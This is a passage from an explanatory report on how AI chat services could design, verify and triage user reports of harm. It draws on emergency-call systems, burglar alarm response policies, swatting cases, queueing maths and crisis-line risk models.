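The best numbers come from *If you’re at risk of domestic abuse, remember the Silent Solution* (2020), by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales. It gives about 20,000 silent 999 calls a day, of which about 5,000 went to the automated system. The system detected 55 in about 50 of these, so it passed about 50 calls to the police instead of 5,000. A phone in a pocket is unlikely to dial 55 in answer to a recording.

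Operators identify far more callers who may need help by listening than through key presses. *Police should review and improve the information given about Silent Solutions* (2016), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council, reports that in October 2016 operators passed about 60,000 calls to the police, nearly 2,000 a day, because of background noise or other suspicious circumstances, even though the caller had not asked for help. The comparison with 50 is rough because the years differ, but the 55 step is clearly a last chance for callers whom the operator could not assess.

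Campaigners object that too few people know about the 55 option. Women's Aid, a domestic abuse charity, polled over 2,200 people and found that 53% of women and 49% of Britons had not heard of it (Oppenheim, 2024, *The emergency phone number you have never heard of*). The recording explains what to do, so the poll doesn't show that half of the people in danger would fail to press 55. Not knowing matters most for callers who believe that silence is enough and have hidden the phone, turned the sound off or hung up.

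Kerry Power, a woman in Devon, thought that the police had her number and would come if she made a silent 999 call. Her partner murdered her. The police watchdog's investigation also found that the local force had not followed the guidance on silent calls. Her death led to the IOPC's awareness campaign in 2019.

Nobody has published how many genuine callers the system cuts off. Suppose it misses half of them, so that 50 of the 4,950 calls it ends each day are genuine. If police staff spent 20 minutes on each of the 4,950 calls, they would need 1,650 hours a day, or 33 hours for each genuine caller found. That would take more than 200 staff on eight-hour shifts every day. Many people would think finding those callers worth the expense, but the same staff might save more lives answering calls from people who can speak.

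A similar trial in California had a more obvious benefit. In January 2001, the Highway Patrol began moving seemingly empty calls at busy times to a separate queue, where callers had to press any number or say yes. Over five weeks, the average wait for a dispatcher fell from 93 seconds to eight. The Highway Patrol abandoned the system after a phone company's lawyers suggested that the company might sue and representatives of deaf people pointed out that it didn't suit deaf callers' needs. The same problem arises with any test that depends on one sense or one movement, so a report form should also work with a screen reader and without a mouse.

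If the user does nothing, the iPhone places the call, while the British system ends it. Apple's choice makes sense for a driver who may be unconscious, and Britain's makes sense when thousands of silent calls a day come from phones in pockets. A chatbot's report form should follow the British example and not send itself when someone opens it and then stops, since most people who do that will have opened it by accident or changed their minds.

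But some unfinished reports will be genuine. Baltimore police have acknowledged problems with their handling of 911 hang-ups and now require an officer to respond (Fenton, 2026, *Baltimore Police are supposed to check on 911 hang-ups*). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that sending officers to every landline hang-up has limited effectiveness, because they usually find no crime. A chat service can follow up with less effort by keeping the draft and asking the user later whether to send it, as long as the reminder appears only inside the report page, where an abusive partner who picks up the phone is less likely to see it.

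### Urgent or routine

Some American cities offer a second number, 311, to keep calls that aren't emergencies out of the 911 queue. This system leaves the sorting to callers, who have to know both numbers and choose between them.

A report form can ask, "Is someone in danger right now?" A factual question like this is easier to answer than a choice among a company's categories. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed found those categories confusing, and one wanted a single button with an optional comment.

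Some people will answer yes to get a faster reply. Residents of areas with severe drug or prostitution problems sometimes exaggerate when they call 911, out of fear and frustration, so a yes isn't enough to establish how urgent a report is. It can still get the report to a human reviewer sooner, who can check the claim against the conversation. Slow replies also tempt people to exaggerate, so answering routine reports promptly should reduce false claims of urgency.

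### Sending the conversation

A reviewer can do very little with a report that says only "the chatbot told my son something dangerous". *Shouting into the Void*, a study by the writers' organisation PEN America with the technology non-profit Meedan, found that social media users rarely had a chance to explain why a post was abusive, so moderators could lack the context they needed. Users facing a stream of abuse often had to report dozens or hundreds of messages one at a time.

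A chat service can solve the problem by attaching the conversation to the report, but the conversation may reveal a medical history or an affair. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of encrypted messaging apps weighed the privacy risk when deciding how much to report. A company that attaches everything will lose reports from people with the most private conversations, who may include those in the most trouble.

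The form should show the messages it will send and let the user remove any of them. The reported answer and the messages around it can be selected by default, because a reviewer may read an answer about overdoses differently if a nurse asked the question. The reviewer also needs to see where the user has removed something. Otherwise a malicious user could ask for a villain's speech, delete the request, and report the speech as a threat.

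### Confirming receipt

In Loves Park, Illinois, 911 hang-ups rose between 1993 and 1994. The phone company had moved the city's other calls to a digital system, so callers were used to hearing ringing immediately. Calls to 911 still began with a short silence. Callers took the silence to mean the call had failed and hung up before an operator could answer. The 911 supervisor asked the phone company to replace the silence with a false ring, and hang-ups fell back to their previous level, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Problem*.

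The operators were no faster than before, but callers waited because they could tell the call was going through. A form that shows no response when the user presses "Send" will cause the same trouble. Some people will press again and create duplicates, and others will leave.

Users who get an instant "thank you" still need to hear the decision later. Several people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that platforms had ignored their flags, or had promised a decision and never sent one, and that this made them less likely to flag again. One interviewee saw a post claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying and thought it should come down, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Because she never filed a report, Twitter could not have learned from its statistics that it had lost one.

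PEN America and Meedan heard similar complaints in nearly two dozen interviews with writers, journalists, technologists and others. Azmina Dhrodia, an expert on gender and technology, said that people who constantly feel they are wasting their time will stop reporting. Sarah Fathallah, a researcher, had to go back to a harasser's page to learn that Instagram had suspended the account she had reported.

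Neither study measures how many reports platforms lose by not responding to users. Zhang and colleagues interviewed only people who had flagged something within the past month, so their sample excluded anyone who had given up completely, and the loss may be greater than the interviews suggest. The remedy is at least easy to provide. Participants described something like parcel tracking, with a message when the report arrives, another at each stage and a final decision. PEN America recommends a page where users can follow their reports, and notes that YouTube already had a better one for copyright complaints than for abuse reports.

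Some people do not want to be easy to trace. One participant received insulting private messages from the owner of an account she had flagged. Tracking must therefore be visible only to the reporter.

### Article 16 and the complaint against Meta

European law already requires some of this. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store material that users provide. They must let anyone notify them electronically of content that the person considers illegal, through a form that is easy to find and use. The form has to make it possible to include:

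- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

If the sender gives contact details, the service must confirm receipt without undue delay, and later send its decision and explain how to challenge it. It must also disclose any use of automation in handling the notice. The Act's preamble adds that the form should be close to the reported content and should let senders identify themselves without requiring it.

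The article clearly covers a chatbot conversation that a user has shared on a public page, but it is less clear whether it covers a private answer. It covers only illegal content, so it excludes advice that is lawful but dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder.

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken these rules on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said that people trying to flag illegal content, including child sexual abuse and terrorist material, faced unnecessary steps and extra demands. It also said that Meta appeared to use "dark patterns", interface designs that confuse or discourage people, and that its reporting system might therefore be ineffective. Meta denied breaching the Act. It said it had changed its reporting options, appeals process and data access tools since the Act came into force, and was confident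 that these met the requirements.

After a preliminary finding, a company can inspect the Commission's file, reply and offer changes before any final decision. If the final decision goes against Meta, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A confirmation page stops accidental reports, and asking for the exact location helps the reviewer. But these extra steps also make tired people give up, so a drop in reports could come from either effect. To tell which, a company could record where people abandon the form and ask a sample of them why.

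### A standard report for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems. The proposal is modeled on software security, where researchers have established ways to tell a company about a security flaw in its product. The paper argues that AI lacks equally developed reporting methods, so outside researchers who find a problem may not know whom to tell, what to include or whether the company will take legal action against them.

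Their form records the system and its version, when the flaw appeared, what happened and how to reproduce it. It also covers which policy the behaviour breaks, how serious and common the flaw may be, and whom it affects. Further questions depend on the type of case, such as whether someone has already been harmed. A standard format would let a researcher send one report to several companies, which is useful because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

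The proposal is mainly for people who test AI systems, and a frightened parent can't be expected to estimate how common a flaw is. But most of the technical fields need no effort from an ordinary user. When a report comes from inside a chat service, the company already knows the model version and the time.

### A form for a chat service

The following sketch applies these lessons to a chatbot. Nobody has tested this exact combination.

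| What the user sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Report" beneath every answer, and the same form on a public page | People look next to the problem, and some have no account |
| "Is someone in danger right now?" | Urgent cases skip the routine queue |
| "What went wrong?", with a few plain choices and "Something else" | Reviewers can route the report, and nobody has to guess a category |
| The reported answer and the messages around it, each with a tick box | The reviewer gets context and the user decides what to share |
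| "Anything to add?" (optional) | The user can explain what the messages don't show |
| Email address (optional), with a promise not to show it to anyone the user reports | The company can reply or ask questions, and people who fear retaliation can leave it blank |
| A summary page with "Send" and "Cancel" | A stray tap or a test press sends nothing |
| A report number, the time and a date for the next update | The user knows that the report has arrived and when to expect news |

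The service adds the model version and the time itself, so that engineers can try to reproduce the answer.

If a user answers that someone is in danger, the form should first show the local emergency number, because even OpenAI's target for reviewing a Trusted Contact case is an hour. The user should then be able to send the report with one more tap and fill in the rest afterwards. This will let more accidental reports through, but under the threshold rule they are worth reading when a life may be at stake.

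When a reviewer closes the case, the user gets a short message with the outcome. If the report was about another person's account, the message leaves out which evidence decided the case, since a student trying to get a classmate banned could use that information to write a more convincing false report.

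## Checking a report before acting on it

A completed report form shows a reviewer what the sender believes, or wants the company to believe. *Verification* means looking for further evidence before acting. Police forces in North America have argued for decades about how much evidence to require before responding to a burglar alarm. Some count both alarm calls and crimes, so their records are the best available guide to what extra checks achieve.

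### Two phone calls

In a monitored alarm system, a sensor that detects movement or an opened door sends a signal to a monitoring company. The company phones the building, and if nobody answers or the person who answers doesn't know the right code, it calls the police. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that between 94% and 99% of the alarms that American police answer are false. Two officers usually spend 20 minutes on each. In a British study it cites, insects set off 30% of the alarms and pets another 10%.

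The easiest check is a second phone call. The two-call rule requires a burglar alarm monitoring company to try two numbers, such as the owner's home and mobile, before it calls the police. False alarm calls fell by around 25% to 40% in cities that adopted the rule, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Seattle introduced it in January 2009. If a company had not made both calls, the police refused the report and told the company to make them and ring back, according to Sims (2010) in *Seattle Cops Try to Avoid False Auto Dialer Burglary Calls*.

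Seattle's police answered about 25,000 alarm calls a year before the city passed an ordinance against false alarms in 2004, and almost 15,000 a year afterwards. The city used the lower figure to argue that it still needed to cut responses, so the ordinance probably caused most of the drop, rather than the second phone call. In 2023 the city's 911 centre received about 13,000 alarm calls, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a written report of a crime, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*.

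A phone call is weak evidence about a burglar alarm because the person who answers may be on holiday and know no more about the house than the monitoring company does. A call identifies false alarms caused by owners who forgot the code, but if nobody answers, the police are left with the same uncertain alarm. The police also can't tell whether the company really made both calls.

### Proof before the police come

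Under the stricter policy of *verified response*, police respond to a burglar alarm only if evidence besides the sensor supports it. Seattle adopted this policy on 1 October 2024, and officers now respond only if audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness suggests a break-in. In a letter to alarm companies that KIRO 7 published, the police department said it could not prioritise a patrol when a crime was very unlikely. The department had about 930 fully trained officers, down from nearly 1,400 before the pandemic (Bosch, 2024, *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns*).

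At 2023 volumes, the rule could spare the police about 12,500 fruitless visits a year. It also applies to the roughly 500 calls that did involve a crime, and nobody has published how many of those were backed by a camera or a witness.

The strength of the evidence matters too. Some alarm systems let an operator listen to live sound from the building and decide whether to call the police. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that London's Metropolitan Police found 80% of alarms checked this way were still false, and police in Fremont, California, found 96% were. Seattle accepts audio as evidence, so some of its "verified" calls will probably be false as well.

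Seattle police still respond to every robbery, panic and duress alarm without asking for any of this. (A person sets off a duress alarm while under threat, for example by typing a special code.) The department explains that a person triggers these alarms deliberately to report a possible threat to life, while a burglar alarm only detects motion or a broken contact.

Alarms that a person sets off can still be inaccurate. Salt Lake City has required proof of a break-in since December 2000, but it exempts these alarms. In 2001 its officers answered 898 alarms, most of them false panic, robbery and duress alarms. Only five were valid, or about 0.6%, no better than burglar alarms had been. By the threshold rule, answering all 898 was right if ignoring a genuine alarm would have been at least 180 times as bad as a wasted visit. Most people would accept that ratio for a shop assistant with a gun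 pointed at her.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says it is unrealistic to ask someone who has just pressed a panic button for more evidence. It suggests charging for false panic alarms afterwards. Seattle bills alarm companies twice as much for a false panic alarm as for a false burglar alarm, according to the city's *Alarm System Monitoring*. A chat service should likewise help a user who reports that she is in danger before asking her to prove it.

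### Pittsburgh's queue

Pittsburgh's figures were even more lopsided than Seattle's. Its police answered 9,097 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and 39 of them produced a police report, according to WPXI's *Pittsburgh police announce changes to the way they respond to burglar alarms*. Most of the 39 concerned vandalism or objects thrown through windows. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports that six involved a real alarm, with a break-in under way or a suspect nearby. The calls took 4,166 staff hours, almost 700 for each of the six.

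Since 15 April 2024 the city has sorted alarms by the evidence behind them. Officers go quickly to panic and hold-up alarms, to sensitive places such as gun shops and hospitals, and to alarms supported by a witness, a camera or a sound recording. They also go quickly when sensors are triggered in sequence, such as a window alarm followed by movement inside the building, because a draught or a cat is less likely to set off both. Police still respond to all other alarms, but later, as non-urgent calls.

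The police chief, Larry Scirotto, said the second piece of evidence should make a break-in "more probable to be in progress than not". Under the threshold rule, that is a threshold of one half, which would be right if a missed burglary were no worse than a wasted urgent visit. Many shopkeepers would say a missed burglary is worse. But the choice of threshold matters less because alarms below it stay in the queue and can still get a slower response.

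After Scirotto announced the change in February 2024, a burglar hit the same downtown clothing shop twice in one week. Officers did not respond immediately to one of the alarms because they thought the new rule applied, though it had not yet taken effect. The owner discovered the burglary in progress, but the thief had gone by the time police arrived. The two break-ins cost the shop nearly $20,000 in clothing. A police spokesperson blamed a supervisor's mistake, according to WPXI's *Confusion sparked over Pittsburgh police response to burglary alarms*, and officers told the station they didn't know whether to answer alarms. Reviewers at an AI company could also apply a new standard of proof too early if managers announced it before explaining it.

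### What happened to burglary

Salt Lake City has the best data on critics' fear that burglars will learn nobody is coming under verified response. When an alarm goes off there, a private guard goes to the building, usually for about $35, and calls the police if there are signs of a break-in. Police then treat the call as urgent. Guards typically arrive in six to 15 minutes, compared with an average of 40 minutes for police before the city adopted this system.

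Officers' alarm visits fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001. Their average travel time to the most urgent calls of all kinds fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half minutes in 2002, even though the city had fewer patrol officers.

Blackstone and colleagues estimated the policy's effect on burglary with a method called synthetic control. They combined data from nine cities that had not adopted the policy, weighting each city so that the combination resembled Salt Lake City before the change. Over the next 16 years, Salt Lake City had 560 fewer burglaries a year than this comparison predicted, a gap equal to 26% of its total in 2000. A second method gave reductions of 7% to 23%, not all of them statistically significant.

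They do not claim that the policy caused the fall, and there are good reasons for caution. Their data covered only ten cities, and wider, rebuilt motorways may have let police travel faster. The raw count of burglaries also rose at first, from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002, before a long decline. Alarm companies in California later cited an increase in Salt Lake City when they lobbied against the policy. Both sides can quote accurate figures from the city by choosing different years. The data make a large, lasting rise in burglary look unlikely, but they are too limited to show that the policy reduces it.

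There is less evidence from Seattle. Burglaries there fell by 18% in 2025, the first full year of the new rule, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026). But ArcaMax (2026) reports that overall crime in the city also fell by 18%, and that the decline was largely similar across the country, so the drop in burglaries can't be attributed to the alarm rule. In the first part of 2026, burglaries in the city's North Precinct were up by 7.5%, according to the Seattle Police Department (2026). The city's page about the policy still gives the 2023 count of alarm calls, so the public can't see how many calls the rule has removed.

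In other cities, results varied widely. Milwaukee's false alarms fell by 97% in two years, while those in Broomfield, Colorado, fell by 7%. A senior Broomfield police official told Blackstone and colleagues that officers could still choose to answer alarms at quiet times and that the city rarely fined anyone. A rule probably won't change much if staff can ignore it.

### The alarm industry's objections

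The Security Industry Alarm Coalition (SIAC), a trade group, argues that verified response punishes careful customers. It says that 85% of Seattle's alarm users have no false alarms in a given year, yet about 60,000 of them must now upgrade their systems to get a police visit. It also points out that a family asleep at home usually switches off its indoor motion detectors, so a door sensor that trips at 2 a.m. may be the only evidence of an intruder. Some owners will check for themselves, and a burglar might attack them. Washington Alarm, a local company, told FOX 13 Seattle (*Seattle Police*) that it could not upgrade 65,000 systems with two weeks' notice.

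These are reasonable objections, although the industry has money at stake. Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City were 62% lower in the five years after the change than in the five years before.

Public opposition has often led cities to drop the requirement for proof. Dallas repealed its rule for business alarms 21 months after the council approved it, even though alarm calls had fallen by 45% and business burglaries by 0.6% (SecurityInfoWatch, *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy*). Madison, Wisconsin, also rescinded its rule (Margulies, 2025, *SIAC Alert*). San Jose became the eleventh American city to give up the policy (Wolfe, 2019, *San Jose, Calif. Drops Verified Response Program After Spike in Burglaries*). Its police chief cited rising burglaries, which the city projected would increase by 17%. But San Jose had required proof since 2011, so the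 rule is a poor explanation for a sudden rise about seven years later.

The alarm industry would prefer cities to demand proof only from addresses with repeated false alarms. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Eases False-Alarm Restrictions* reports that the city's police commission chose a similar rule. The commission had approved strict verification but never put it into practice, and it then voted to allow each address two false alarms a year before requiring proof. Alarm calls in Los Angeles fell by about half in 2005.

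Pittsburgh's data suggest why the saving would be about that size. Nearly 1,500 addresses produced 6,857 of its 9,097 calls in 2023. Exempting the first two calls at each of those addresses would leave about 3,900 calls that needed proof, or 42% of the total. Officers would still have to answer the other 5,200 or so, nearly all of them false. The compromise is easier on customers with good records, but it would recover less than half of the wasted time. Cities are still arguing over it. *SIAC Brings Alarm Industry Perspective to IACP Policy Discussions* (Bosch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a committee of the International Association of Chiefs of Police was considering changes to the association's model alarm ordinance.

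### Swatting

A false report about another person can do more harm than a false burglar alarm, which mostly wastes police time. In *swatting*, for example, someone makes a hoax emergency report to send armed police to a victim's address, and the victim can be killed. The name comes from SWAT, the special weapons and tactics units of American police.

In December 2017, two players of the game *Call of Duty* argued online. One of them got a third man, Tyler Barriss, to make a hoax call about an address in Wichita, Kansas, that the other player had given. Barriss pretended to be a gunman holding his family hostage. Police surrounded the house and shot and killed Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the argument. Barriss received a 20-year prison sentence. In Tennessee in 2020, Mark Herring died of a heart attack after a hoax call brought police to his home. The hoaxers wanted his Twitter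 name, @Tennessee.

A panic alarm sends police to the building where someone pressed the button, so a false alarm usually harms the people who caused it. A swatter, who makes a false report to send armed police to someone else's address, may be hundreds of miles away and is in no danger. This is a reason to act on a plea for help with little evidence but to check an accusation more carefully, even when both concern a threat to life.

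After Finch's death, Seattle's police set up a registry where people who fear a hoax call, such as those who stream video games to large audiences, can record their address in advance. Officers still respond to calls about a registered address, but they know about the concern before they arrive. An AI company could similarly add a note to the account of a user who has been the target of malicious reports, so that the next reviewer knows this when reading a new accusation.

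### What a chat log can settle

An AI company that receives a report about a conversation can often open the conversation, whereas a police dispatcher who hears that a man has taken hostages cannot see into the house. The company can therefore do most of the checking itself, unlike Seattle, which expects the alarm owner to buy a camera. Requiring evidence from the person reporting can suppress genuine reports. A girl who glimpsed a threat on a friend's phone has no screenshot, so a company that insists on one will lose her report. She may be able to give the friend's name or email address and the rough time, which could be enough to find the conversation.

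A reviewer can work through four questions.

**Does the conversation exist?** Suppose a student fakes a screenshot in which a classmate plans an attack with a chatbot's help. A reviewer can find within minutes that the classmate's account holds no such conversation. That makes the accusation much weaker, though the classmate may have deleted the chat or used a different account. The reviewer should check the accusation rather than the sender's paperwork. According to CBS News' *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary* (2026), police did not respond to a November 2026 break-in at a Sacramento restaurant because the owner's alarm permit had expired. A missing email address has no more bearing on whether a threat is real than the permit had on whether a burglar was inside.

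A log is very strong evidence when the complaint is about the AI system itself. If a mother reports that a chatbot told her son to stop taking his insulin, the log will show whether it did.

**Did the user mean it?** The log is much weaker evidence of intent. A novelist may write a murderer's plans in the first person without mentioning the novel, and someone planning a murder may claim to be writing a novel. Reviewers can look for details that a story rarely needs, such as a real neighbour's name and the hours when she is alone. But careful novelists also research real places, and a real attacker may never mention a target.

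A chat log can show which account sent a message, but not who typed it, because siblings share tablets and couples share passwords. The spiteful student from the earlier example doesn't need to fake a screenshot if he can pick up his classmate's unlocked laptop, type a threat into the chatbot and report it. The log will then match his false accusation. Sign-in records may show an unfamiliar device, but they won't help if he used the victim's own laptop. A company that treats its logs as proof of identity could make this kind of swatting more convincing than a phone call.

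A second piece of evidence from a different source can remedy the last two problems, as in Pittsburgh's sequence of sensors. In the running example, the filter passes on 1,800 genuine reports and 49,900 false ones. If a second check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would pass on 1,620 genuine reports and 2,495 false ones. Precision would rise from 3.5% to 39%, but another 180 genuine reports would be set aside.

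A second source adds more evidence when it is independent of the first. Two pieces of software that read the same violent paragraph will tend to make the same mistake about it. Ten classmates who repeat one rumour about a student provide little more evidence than one would, but a teacher who has separately noticed that the student is giving away his belongings adds a great deal.

Reviewers could also question the user directly, much as an alarm company phones the homeowner. This works well when the worry is self-harm, because the question itself can help, but badly when the user may be planning to hurt someone, since he can lie, delete the conversation or guess who reported him.

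### A ladder of responses

The checks take time, but the company can act before finishing them all. It can take easily reversed steps on weak evidence and keep investigating while it decides whether to take steps that are harder to undo. No AI company has published a ladder of responses like the following one, which applies the threshold rule and the lessons of burglar alarms and swatting.

| Response | Harm if the report is false | Enough evidence to act |
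|---|---|---|
| Preserve the conversation and read it | Staff read a private chat for nothing | A report that identifies the conversation |
| Show the user a helpline, or ask if they are safe | A moment's annoyance | The report, or the user's own words |
| Pause a shared link or one risky feature for a day | Some inconvenience, soon undone | The log contains what the sender described |
| Notify a contact whom the user chose | An awkward phone call | A reviewer has read the surrounding messages and finds the danger serious |
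| Close the account | Lost work and conversations, which an appeal may restore | A clear breach in context, and no sign that somebody else typed it |
| Refer the user to the police | A frightening visit, an arrest or worse | All of the above and, if time allows, independent evidence that the threat is real |

Stopping an AI system for other users also needs proof, but it raises separate problems because a wrong halt affects everyone who relies on the system.

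For a given danger, the more harm a response does when it is unnecessary, the more likely the danger must be to justify it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that failing to stop a planned killing does 10,000 units of harm. If an unnecessary message to a friend does one unit, sending it is justified when the probability of a real plan is above about 0.01%. If an unnecessary visit by two polite officers does 100 units, the threshold is about 1%, and if an unnecessary armed raid does 2,500, it is 20%. For a lesser danger, such as insults, every threshold would be higher.

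Requiring the most proof for a police referral can be dangerous if reviewers work through each lesser response before considering one. If a report says the attack is this afternoon, they should search for the conversation, read it and prepare the referral at once.

The gap between 1% and 20% also means that the wording of a referral matters. In Wichita, a caller claimed to be the killer, and officers came armed for a siege. An AI company can send both sides of the conversation and list what it could not confirm, such as whether the threats are part of a work of fiction, whether several people use the account, or whether the first report came from a classmate with a grudge. The police may then decide to knock on the door and ask questions.

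## Deciding which reports are read first

*Triage* means deciding which reports people look at first, later or not at all. In the running example, 51,700 reports a week get past the filter. If reviewers open them in order of arrival, a threat sent on Friday afternoon waits behind thousands of complaints about rude answers. Crisis services have faced a similar problem. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of its chats and 56% of its texts, and many similar services took messages first come, first served.

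### A score for each report

An operator can do triage by calculation. It needs four estimates for each report: the probability *p* that the report is genuine, the harm *S* that will follow if nobody responds, the share *r* of that harm that each hour of delay adds, and the review time *t* in minutes. The report's score is then:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p \times S \times r}{t}$$

The top of the fraction is the average harm caused by an hour's delay. Dividing by review time reduces total harm by moving quicker reports forward. Suppose two reports each cause 3 units of harm per hour of waiting, and one takes six minutes to review and the other 30. If the reviewer opens the short one first, the long one waits an extra six minutes, which adds 0.3 units of harm. In the opposite order, the short one waits an extra 30 minutes, which adds 1.5 units. The same comparison for any two neighbouring reports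 in the queue shows that the one with more hourly harm per minute of review time should go first. Scheduling researchers call this the cμ rule.

Here are four reports with invented numbers. Harm is measured in the same units as in the earlier example, where an unprevented killing counted as 10,000.

| Report | *p* | Harm if ignored | Added per hour | Review time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
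| Someone plans an attack this afternoon | 3.5% | 10,000 | 20% | 12 min | 5.8 |
| The chatbot is giving wrong insulin doses | 30% | 1,000 | 1% | 6 min | 0.5 |
| An agent is emailing a firm's customers | 60% | 50 | 10% | 30 min | 0.1 |
| The chatbot was rude | 50% | 1 | 1% | 3 min | 0.002 |

The report of an attack is read first, although it is the least likely of the four to be real. The insulin and email reports are the pair from the previous paragraph.

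The rule can badly misrank reports if the operator counts only the harm to the person in the report. A mother may report harmful advice that a chatbot gave her son last month. Delay adds nothing to that harm, so *r* is zero and her report goes to the bottom. But the chatbot may be giving other teenagers the same advice tonight, and the score has to include the harm to them.

According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Facebook sorts posts for review into queues by type and ranks each queue by predicted views, predicted severity and expected review time. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that suits her language and skills and gives her the top post. She can keep the post, remove it, send it to another queue or put it back. Facebook also built a simulator, described in *QUEST* (2021), to help plan staffing and routing.

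Predicted views are a reasonable measure of how fast a public post does harm, but they don't work for a private chatbot conversation, which has one reader. An AI company would have to estimate that speed from the danger described in the report, or from the number of other users likely to get the same answer.

Those estimates also go out of date. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that the harm from delaying a post's review depends on its views, which are hard to predict and grow irregularly, and it develops a scoring method for such cases. With user reports, the harm from delay can change even less regularly. If an attack is due at three o'clock, an hour's delay may do no harm in the morning but could be fatal at half past two. Software should therefore recalculate scores while reports wait.

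### Why a busy queue suddenly gets slow

Suppose one reviewer spends six minutes on an average report, and reports arrive at random moments. Her *load* is the share of her working time that incoming reports fill. If review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the average wait before she opens a report is:

$$\text{wait} = \text{review time} \times \frac{\text{load}}{1 - \text{load}}$$

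| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's load from 50% to 80% adds 18 minutes to the average wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds eight hours. Reports arrive in clumps, and she can work off a clump only in her spare time. In an eight-hour shift, she has 96 minutes of spare time at 80% load and about five minutes at 99%. A manager who gives more work to a reviewer who is idle for a tenth of the day may remove the spare time that keeps the queue short.

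Waits are much shorter in large teams. If 136 people shared the running example's 51,700 reports from a single queue, their load would be 95%, but the average wait would be under a minute, because somebody is nearly always about to finish a report. However, operators rarely have a single queue, because they divide the work by language, type of harm and shift. If only one Danish speaker is on duty at 3 a.m., reports in Danish wait as long as the table shows.

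Reading urgent reports first greatly shortens their wait and makes the others wait slightly longer. Suppose incoming reports take up 95% of a reviewer's time and a tenth of them are urgent. If she opens reports in order of arrival, they wait 114 minutes on average. If she always takes an urgent report next, urgent reports wait about six minutes on average and the rest wait 126.

Reading urgent reports first works that well only while the urgent group is small. If 60% of reports counted as urgent, they would wait 13 minutes on average, and the other 40% would wait almost four and a half hours. An operator that adds another category to the urgent list after each scandal will eventually lose most of the benefit.

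### A share of attention for the bottom of the queue

Ranking cannot shorten a queue when reports arrive faster than staff can read them. Suppose the running example's reports rise by 10%, to 56,870 a week, while the staff can still read only 51,700. If they read reports in order of arrival, the backlog would grow until, after ten weeks, each new report waited a week. If they read the highest-ranked reports first, they would still reach those quickly, but they would never read the lowest-ranked 5,170 from each week.

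Some low-scoring reports will be genuine, because the score depends on what the sender wrote. A frightened child who writes "he's being weird again" gives the software very little information to score.

One remedy is to raise a report's score the longer it waits, so that each report eventually reaches the top. During an overload, however, this fills the front of the queue with old complaints, so operators should stop ageing reports from overtaking urgent ones. Another remedy is to reserve some staff time for reports drawn at random from the rest of the queue. If reviewers spend 95% of their hours on the top-ranked reports, they read 49,115 of them. In the remaining hours they can read 2,585 of the other 7,755, so even the lowest-ranked report has a one-in-three chance of being read. The reports that lose a guaranteed reading are those just above the old cut-off, which scored only slightly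 higher than those just below it. The random draw also lets the operator estimate how many genuine reports its ranking places too low.

If nobody will read a report, the company should tell the sender, who can then call a helpline or the school instead of waiting for an answer.

### Ranking people by what they write

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, has described its ranking in more detail than most operators. It began in 2013 with a list of 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide", that staff chose mainly by instinct. If one of them appeared in a person's first few messages, the software moved the conversation to the top of the queue and highlighted it in orange. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) reports that the list flagged people who wrote that they were *not* suicidal and missed one who wrote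 "I am walking towards the bridge".

The charity replaced the list with a model that learned which words and phrases go with high risk. Its training examples came from the counsellors, who fill in a survey after each conversation. A person counts as at imminent risk if they are thinking of suicide and have a plan, the means to carry it out and a time within the next 24 hours. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

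The fall in false alarms is impressive, but the 13% fall in misses is small. If the word list missed 30% of people at imminent risk, the model would still miss about 26%. Crisis Text Line also reported that the model was 90.2% accurate, which means little without knowing what share of people in the test were at imminent risk. If fewer than 9.8% were, a program that flagged nobody would have been more accurate.

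Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a later model, a group of neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. By then the charity could reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. On 1 December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of messages, including one from someone who had just taken an overdose. The software put that message first, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour.

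The model still missed about one in seven people at severe risk. If the 94% covers only the people it flagged, then about 81% of those at severe risk got both the flag and the quick reply. The charity's post doesn't give the share of flags that were false, so we can't tell how much of the urgent queue they filled. The model also read only the opening messages, so a person who started by talking about homework kept a low rank. The labels also leave out people who gave up waiting, because counsellors couldn't record their risk.

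Crisis Text Line uses its model to order the queue, not to close conversations. A person whose risk the model underestimates waits longer but can still reach a counsellor. The same error rate would be far more dangerous in a filter that permanently set reports aside.

### Language models as triage tools

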